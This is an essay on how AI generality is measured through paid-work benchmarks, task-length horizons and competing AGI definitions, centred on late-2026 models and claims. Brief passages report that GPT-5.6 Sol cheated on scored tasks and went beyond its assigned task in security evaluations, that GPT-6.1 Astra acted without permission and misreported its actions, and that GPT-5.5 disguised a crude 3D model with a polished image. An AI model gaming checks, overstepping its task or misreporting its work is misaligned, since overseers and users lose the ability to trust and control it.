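ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can create new ideas, not only apply known ones. Earlier tests in the series compared AI with ordinary people, using tasks that untrained people could do but AI failed. If most people also fail to come up with new ideas on demand, low scores on ARC-AGI-4 could show that AI falls short of the best human inventors, but not that it is less general than an ordinary person.

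## Measuring generality by paid work and task length

The games in ARC-AGI-3 take people a few minutes each and are not work that employers need done. Another way to measure generality is to test AI on work that employers and clients pay for, from drafting contracts to mixing sound effects. The payment shows that someone wants the result. This approach also fits what is probably the best-known definition of AGI, the one in OpenAI's charter.

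### What OpenAI's definition leaves open

Anyone who wants to test a system against OpenAI's wording ("highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work") has to settle several things first:

- Which work counts? "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages, and the mix of work changes over time.
- Whose performance does the system have to beat, and does "outperform" mean better, faster or cheaper?
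- How much autonomy does it need? Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, replaced "highly autonomous systems" with "automated systems", which is a weaker condition. A payroll program is automated, but hardly anyone would call it highly autonomous.
- Does physical work count? Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, so a system could do very well in an office and badly everywhere else.

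The plural "systems" also makes the definition ambiguous, because a collection of narrow programs, one for each occupation, could together meet it even if none of them was general.

Recent claims that AGI has arrived have not settled how to define or measure it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, gave no definition or test when they made such claims in September.

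### Comparing finished work with an expert's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on work from 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. For each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US economic output, it covers the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Another professional from the same occupation compares the human's product with the AI's without being told which is which. Each comparison usually takes more than an hour.

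Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models tested in 2025 on the 220 tasks that OpenAI published. Judges rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

A later variant, GDPval-AA v2, gives models Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The lead doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

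Parity on GDPval also saves less labour than one might expect, because someone still has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time it takes to try the model once and redo the task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time an expert needs to review its work, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it this way made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, experts would have been faster working alone. Margondai and colleagues make a similar objection to the popular claim that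 models do such tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper, since it leaves out the time and money spent specifying and checking the work.

The requests are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The test excludes work that requires talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing a lot that nobody has written down. Judges also differ in their tastes, and two experts who judged the same pair of products agreed only 71% of the time.

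### Real freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects. They collected 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and they keep 230 private. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover. Another wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan and photos. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours.

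The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate:

| Agent | Published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
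| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the July score from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better harnesses explain some of the rise. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 to $150 per project, and had added a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would.

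GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but an automation rate of only 1.7% on the freelance projects, although both tests use professional work done on a computer. GDPval has many documents and spreadsheets, which suited the models of 2025. The freelance projects more often involve 3D models, video or sound, and agents at the time sometimes delivered 8 seconds of video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. A model's apparent ability to do paid work therefore depends heavily on which work the testers sample.

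Human judges make the index expensive to run, but automated judges have so far been too lenient. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model, but the 3D model itself was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The human judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in 2025, but agreeing was easy when nearly every project was an obvious failure. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves.

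The index leaves out projects that involve teamwork or talking with the client, such as tutoring. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent could therefore score 100% and still be worse than people at a good deal of remote work.

### How long a task a model can complete

METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. As *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains, METR first pays people to attempt a set of software tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that took one person 1 hour and another 4 hours counts as a 2-hour task. It then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

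p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the task's length and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. This h is the model's time horizon. The model itself may finish much sooner.

A model with a five-hour time horizon may still be too unreliable to trust with five hours of work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete 43% of eight-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% success only on tasks that take people about 7 seconds. The curve is not a reliable guide that far from the middle. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that there are no data at 95% or 99%, the levels that matter for dependable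 work.

The growth in the horizon is easier to interpret than its level. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds in 2019, GPT-5's was about three hours in August 2025, and Claude Mythos's is 16 hours. METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent rate at about tenfold a year.

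METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. To estimate precisely the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest it had. METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

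The tasks differ from most jobs in ways that METR acknowledges. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several: a program must be able to score the result, no other people or agents are involved, and mistakes along the way rarely have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative group of METR's peers. Models can also exploit automatic scoring. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

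Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require the model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, so a five-hour horizon in software would correspond to 3 to 8 minutes on these tasks. The growth rates were much more alike, and Margondai and colleagues cite broadly similar doubling times across nine domains.

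A time horizon doesn't make sense for some mixtures of work. On GDPval, models won less often as tasks got longer, as METR's method assumes. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed level or rose slightly as the time the freelancer had needed increased. A skilled musician can transcribe a short piece of music quickly. The models of mid-2026 could not, but they could finish in minutes some digital art and code that would have taken a person hours. How long a job takes people is a reasonable guide to its difficulty for AI within software, but a poor one across the whole labour market.

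Horizons may also be shorter in everyday use than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI to argue that real research work is messier than benchmark tasks and that models manage much shorter stretches of it. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Some gap between work at two companies and a benchmark of selected tasks is unsurprising, but the slower growth is more of a problem for forecasters who extend METR's trend.

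### Office software and business workflows

Several newer benchmarks test whether agents can operate ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores on three of them at its release in September, and Anthropic's table from November has higher ones for two:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra, September | Later scores, November |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 72.6% on version 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2: 89.3% on version 2.1 |
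| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 53.9%; Claude Fable 5.2: 51.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 59.3% | none |

The OSWorld scores are not directly comparable, because Astra itself scores 79.5% on version 2.1. Both versions here use only tasks that work without internet access. Both also give partial credit, so 89.3% is not the share of tasks that the model finished. For example, an agent that copied an article to a website but lost the footnotes might get most of the credit, even though the result would not be fit to publish.

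Which model ranks first can depend on the scoring method. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a checklist, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785 in the test's Elo ratings.

### How weighting changes the share of work covered

Even a perfect test of every task would not determine whether AI can do "most" work. By Epoch AI's rough figures, the US has 1.7 million software jobs with a median pay of $133,000 and 350,000 writing jobs at about $70,000. Suppose each occupation consists of ten tasks that take equal time. System A can do nine of the software tasks and three of the writing tasks, and system B can do the reverse.

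| Share of work covered | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Each task counts equally | 60% | 60% |
| Weighted by number of jobs | 80% | 40% |
| Weighted by wages | 84% | 36% |
| Jobs that the system can do completely | 0% | 0% |

System A can do most of the work by every measure except the last. System B can do most of it if all tasks count equally, but well under half if they count in proportion to jobs or wages. Neither can take over a single job completely.

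The same thing happens with real scores. In Mazeika and colleagues' first results, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the freelance projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. Manus completed the most projects, 2.5%, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value because the agents mostly succeeded at the cheaper projects.

### From sampled tasks to whole jobs

Testers choose tasks that they can describe fully and grade fairly, so the tasks are not a random sample of what people do at work. An occupation qualifies for GDPval if at least 60% of its tasks are digital, so up to 40% of a qualifying job can fall outside the test. For example, the test could include a nurse's paperwork but not giving an injection. Lee points out that even digital tasks in real jobs are often tied to other tasks, that their goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree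 about whether someone has done them well.

Errors also add up when one task feeds into the next. The analyst firm Signal65 found that the best model it had tested completed 98.6% of single jobs in IT support and similar work, but only about 90% of workflows with five steps. Multiplying the single-job rate across five steps explains most of that drop, since 0.986⁵ is about 0.93. A fair comparison with people would need their error rate on the same workflows. Some mistakes also do far more harm than others, and a win rate counts them all the same. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine the GDPval tasks GPT-5 had lost, and the experts rated about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis.

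When AI takes over part of a job, the rest of the job also changes. Epoch AI gives the example of its own podcast, which its staff prepare for by writing questions in advance. If a model did that better than they do, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation, which nobody had thought of as a separate task. People who forecast that a job will disappear once AI can do the tasks it is known to involve today will therefore tend to predict too early a date.

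Mazeika and colleagues think this process could eventually stop protecting people. Electronic calculators replaced the clerks who did sums by hand, but they could not do the clerks' next jobs. An AI that could do all of today's remote work without overfitting, they argue, would probably have many of the same general mental skills as people, and could do new jobs as they appeared. The condition "without overfitting" is important because a company could also reach a high score by training its models on one kind of project after another.

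## Whether current language models already count as general

None of these tests has a score at which a system counts as AGI, so people who agree about the scores can still disagree about whether AGI exists. That disagreement became public in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI was created. In an interview, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA posted that "AGI has arrived".

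### The September claims

Brockman gave at least a partial reason. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he stressed Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets and web pages, often faster than any person. Huang gave no reason, and neither man named a definition or a test. OpenAI did not repeat the claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

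The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he also argued that Astra falls short of the usual definitions because progress in areas such as programming doesn't establish general ability. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* takes the position in its title. It agrees that Huang's post was closer to marketing than to measurement, but accuses Marcus of changing his standard. Marcus had helped develop the ten-ability definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, but he judged Astra by ten tasks from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks would require superintelligence.

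### Older tests of general intelligence

AGI Society compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950, and found that many of them had never been run on it. In Turing's imitation game, a judge chats by text and decides whether the other party is a person or a machine. The evidence on this test comes from earlier GPT models. In a study at the University of California, San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they recognised the real humans.

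AGI Society also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. This test may be too easy for a neural network, since its builders can rarely explain any particular output in detail.

Astra got nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness, but its other results varied widely. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.2%, even with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects.

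Two of the older proposals are harder to satisfy. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wanted machines to do the tasks that people are paid to do. On the Remote Labor Index, one of the closest existing measures, Astra produced acceptable work on only 20.8% of projects. Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Astra could attempt only by controlling a robot.

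### The case for yes

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their 2023 claim on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. As Musser explains, human brains are a poor guide here because people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not separate language and reasoning so cleanly. Models can also use other programs for tasks they do badly, such as a calculator for long multiplication.

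This is a good argument for breadth, but it provides little evidence about performance, because a model that attempts every task and does most of them badly would still be general in this sense.

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen make the stronger claim that current language models have general intelligence. They use an informal definition of the term, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike design or superhuman ability.

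Chen and colleagues look for evidence at three levels:

1. Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. Expert level: gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
3. Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that the leading models had reached the first two, and they don't require the third, which very few people reach. AI may since have come much closer to the third. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, a stronger, unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one system with what several can do together,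 so the result is better evidence about AI in general than about Astra.

Much of the *Nature* argument is about fairness. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues would judge machines the same way. They add that we usually credit a person with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided.

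People can be judged general on weaker evidence than machines because human abilities tend to go together. GPT-5's uneven scores showed that a machine's abilities may not. Judging a machine fairly therefore takes more tests, including tests of abilities that nobody would think to check in a person.

### What the critics find missing

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so later experience doesn't change the model, even if the software running it saves notes. A column in Infobae argues that saving files is different from learning from experience, and that a system without long-term memory can't be trusted to work alone the way an employee can.

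David Duffy, commenting on the philosophy blog Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, replied by comparing the models' lack of recall to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that destroys people's memory but does not, in his view, stop them from being generally intelligent. That seems right if the question is how well a system thinks today. The comparison gives little support for calling the models general under OpenAI's definition, because a person with severe amnesia would struggle in most jobs.

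**Efficient learning.** Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. People don't meet this standard either, so it describes superintelligence better than general intelligence. Still, children learn to speak from far less language than models need.

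Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. This answer works if intelligence is skill, but if it is efficiency in acquiring skill, as Chollet believes, the faster learner is more intelligent. The philosopher Elisa Freschi also objected on Daily Nous that the gap between a baby and a language model is too large for the comparison. She thinks the baby recognises a pattern, while the model reaches the same result through the sheer quantity of data.

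Astra's results complicate both positions. It trained on an enormous amount of text, but then learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the human baseline. A model can evidently learn inefficiently during training and efficiently afterwards. Efficiency after training matters more to someone who needs an unfamiliar job done.

**Reliability.** Astra makes up facts less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it's unclear how often Astra does so. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the rate fell from 12.2% with Sol to 4.2% with Astra in OpenAI's tests, and from 92% to 51% in Artificial Analysis's tests. The two sets of tests must be measuring quite different things. OpenAI also changed its published figure for Astra to 2.0% after the launch, then changed it back.

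A new version of a model does not always improve on the last. According to OpenAI, Astra never went beyond its assigned task in security evaluations, whereas Sol did so in almost half the cases. Later in September, the company held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, that version sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and did not always report its actions accurately.

Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too, and often assert them confidently. This shows that a general intelligence can make mistakes. But people can often tell where their knowledge is weak. Another commenter on Daily Nous gives the example of a philosophy professor, who could say roughly which of her answers to trust, while a language model's errors are much harder to predict. People can work around a colleague's known weaknesses, so unpredictable errors cause more trouble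 even if they are no more frequent.

Goertzel thinks Astra lacks a creative spark. He has used it and finds that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. If the proposed Navier–Stokes proof is correct, his criticism is hard to apply to AI as a whole, because mathematicians had failed to settle the problem for generations. A critic could still distinguish solving a famous problem from thinking of a problem worth solving, but few people do the second at a high level, so it is an odd requirement for matching human generality.

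Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he is confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, given how uneven the models' abilities are. If AGI has to match every human mental ability, one such failure means Astra isn't AGI. Chen and colleagues, who note that people can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can, require only "almost all" human mental abilities, but nobody has said how many failures that allows.

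### Goals and bodies

Language models mostly act when someone asks them to. Chen and colleagues accept this but deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when consulted. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks they dismiss the objection too quickly. On the view he describes, a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. An oracle might know everything and still be unable to run a small shop, where much of the work is noticing what needs doing. OpenAI's definition also requires "highly autonomous" systems, so an oracle could not meet it however good its answers were.

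In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require control of a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Daniel Story found this inconsistent, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it bias when critics include the human ability to control a body. They could avoid the problem by limiting the definition to tasks that don't involve movement, as Morris and colleagues do, but then their claim would be narrower than "human-level intelligence" suggests.

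### Whether the mechanism matters

Some critics would not be satisfied by any test result. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as comparable black boxes. He argues that nobody fully understands how the human mind works, and that the concept of intelligence comes from human beings. Engineers, however, built language models and know that they work by statistical prediction of tokens. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain the models' behaviour without mentioning intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

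No machine could provide the evidence Vannacci requires, because everything a program does follows from its mechanism, including anything a future program might do that he would want to call intelligent. The same reasoning would suggest that humans had not been intelligent either if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it found a particular proof, any more than knowing that neurons fire explains how a mathematician found one.

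The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument for looking at the mechanism. A large enough look-up table could answer every question well without being intelligent, so good answers alone can't prove intelligence. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and Maudlin says that taking this into account is sound reasoning, not bias.

Maudlin's point is useful for forecasting where it concerns new situations, because a real look-up table fails in them. Astra's success in the private games of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that its abilities extend beyond stored answers, though it doesn't settle whether Astra understands anything.

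### Whether the question has an answer

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks there is no stable definition to judge it by. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* develops this view into a theory, drawing on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described some words in politics, art and morality as essentially contested. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about what these words apply to, because using them is partly a way of praising something. Two critics can know everything about a film and still argue over whether it is art. On this account, Levels of AGI, the ten-ability score and Chollet's efficiency measure assess three different quantities, so more evidence about AI won't make them agree.

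The paper then uses sources from 2024 and 2025 to test, against five families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based purely on task performance supported the claim. Levels of AGI, the ten abilities and skill acquisition did not, and the economic definitions gave no clear result without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One researcher chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so others might sort them differently. Some of the evidence is also out of date, as the paper cites a score of 24% for the best competition entry on Chollet's puzzles, far below what leading models had achieved by mid-2026.

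Its most practical proposal is to ask who wrote a definition, who profits from it, and who can certify or revise it. The definition can affect a company's valuation, contracts and regulation, so one written by a company that sells AI deserves the same suspicion as a safety standard written by the firm it regulates.

Even though the word is contested, whether Astra meets a specified definition is mostly a matter of evidence. The definitions lead to such different conclusions because current models are so uneven. A system that learned continuously, rarely made mistakes and could do any job would satisfy nearly all the definitions, and few people would care about the remaining dispute.

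Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing AI with one person leaves out much of that intelligence. This is a fair warning about claims that AI has surpassed humanity, but it is less of a problem for a definition that requires only that a system can do what one skilled worker does.

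### Replacing AGI with adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues propose dropping the term AGI. They sort its definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or the important tasks humans can do. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and testable, and find that none of the popular ones meets all three requirements. OpenAI's fails, they argue, because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks. They also reject definitions based on human ability because they don't consider humans general.

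They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns a new task. They expect such systems to specialise because effort spent on one task is not available for another, which is also why species adapt to a niche and firms to a market. They favour building these systems with self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, and world models, which predict the consequences of actions so that a system can plan.

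Measuring how fast a system learns is an improvement when considering jobs that don't exist yet. But the new definition still has the problem it was meant to solve, because someone has to decide what is "important", just as someone has to decide which work is economically valuable. The prediction about specialisation is also doubtful, because the success of language models against specialised programs suggests that learning one task can help a system with another more than the divided effort hurts it.

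### What the law counts as general

Lawmakers need definitions they can apply while philosophers still disagree. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models" and defines them without comparing them to people. Under the Act, such a model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products.

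Because "significant generality" is hard to check, the European Commission added an indicator in its July 2025 guidelines. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate either language or images or video from text. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, would count as general-purpose by this indicator. AlphaFold 3 would not meet it because its outputs are molecular structures, although Bengio and colleagues list it as general-purpose. The indicator is not decisive, since the Commission says that a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to qualify even if its training exceeded the threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and it gives the model's developer extra duties.

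On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", except where the law prevents it, but the definition did not change. The order (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*) says that current systems do much more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence.

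Yet the order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the definition covers any machine-based system that works towards goals set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. A program that recommends films therefore counts as "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded the next day by ordering state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

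Trump's order also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects what the systems can do. The order required only that the proposal go to the president, and no text appears to have become public by early December. On 28 November, Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *Accuracy in language*.

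### Verdicts by definition

The table applies the main definitions to the leading language models of late 2026, with whatever tools and harnesses they normally use.

| Definition | Do current models meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended use of language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, since 2023 | They attempt almost any task that a user can describe |
| Almost all human cognitive tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, by their reading | Expert results in many fields; critics point to memory and autonomy |
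| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Yes, since 2023 | At least as good as unskilled people at most mental tasks |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Probably | Strong professional work, but no agreed set of tasks |
| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not in 2025 | GPT-5 scored 57%; newer models have no published total |
| Efficient learning of new skills (Chollet) | Partly | Fewer actions than people in new games, after vast training |
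| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | The best agent completes 41.3% of freelance projects acceptably |
| Automating nearly all non-physical work, including projects of months (METR) | No | Success is already uncertain on tasks that take people a few days |
| General-purpose AI model (EU AI Act) | Yes | Wide range of tasks; no human standard |
| "Super Intelligence" (US order) | Yes, as do narrow programs | The term covers everything the law calls AI |

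## How narrow systems can have transformative effects

Whether a system counts as general doesn't determine how much it will change the world. Nuclear weapons do only one thing, yet they permanently changed relations between the great powers. A narrow AI system might have a comparable effect by speeding up a science, replacing the workers in a large industry or giving some people new power over others. Each of these routes has real systems to examine, but whether they count as transformative depends on how large a change the term requires.

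### How large a change has to be

Besides the rough comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, Karnofsky gives a more detailed definition of transformative AI. It lists three kinds of AI, any one of which would be enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop another technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a revolution.
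- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a revolution itself.

The second kind needs a very broad range of abilities. The first can be limited to one subject, but it would still need several different abilities, because a scientist's work includes reading, forming hypotheses and designing experiments. Only the third could be narrow in every sense. An AI that sped up one important science while people still did part of the work would fail the first condition, but it could still meet the rough definition if the results were large enough.

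To show how high this bar is, Open Philanthropy plotted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than those from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. An AI system that changed the world as much as the Second World War did would therefore not count as transformative.

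Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, propose three levels so that people can also talk about smaller changes:

| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
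| Radically transformative | As above, and extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's definition matches the bottom row, so "transformative" by itself refers to a much smaller change in this scheme than in his. The two senses are easily confused. For example, the research group Convergence Analysis uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks, but its definition requires only significant, irreversible changes that affect all of society, which electricity would satisfy.

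All three levels require a practically irreversible change, meaning one that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity qualifies because people now depend on it, and removing it would disrupt hospitals and trade and probably kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons also qualify because they changed states' incentives, and dismantling every warhead would not erase the knowledge of how to build one.

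Irreversibility alone is a weak test of whether a technology is transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, which people still use although many consider its layout poor. Hardly anyone would say it transformed society. Someone still has to judge whether the domain that changed is important.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define the levels by a technology's potential, because nobody can be sure of its effects in advance. A technology can therefore easily qualify without having had those effects. For systems already in use, the changes they have caused so far are more informative.

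### Breadth of use and breadth of ability

Electricity has no intelligence, and an electric motor can only turn a shaft, but engineers have used that motion to drive lathes, water pumps, lifts and washing machines. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, a technology that starts with much room for improvement and eventually has many uses, wide adoption and many effects on other industries. Steam engines, semiconductors and computers are other standard examples. Nuclear technology usually isn't included because its effects were largely confined to warfare and power generation.

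"General" in "general-purpose technology" describes how people use a technology, while in "artificial general intelligence" it describes what a system can do. A narrow AI system could become a general-purpose technology if many activities needed the one thing it does. For example, courts, hospitals and film studios could all use a program that only transcribes speech. Broad ability makes wide use easier, because language model users can often describe a new task instead of waiting for an engineer to build a new product. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore named language models as one of two plausible routes to the middle level. The other was software that learns to make decisions from large records of past decisions.

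Even a widely used technology can fall short of the top level. Electricity and the internal combustion engine changed daily life enormously, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find that neither alone shifted measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did. In a 2022 work that Convergence Analysis discusses, Ben Garfinkel similarly reserves "revolutionary" for the few general-purpose technologies, such as domesticated crops and the steam engine, that support a fundamental change in how an economy produces things.

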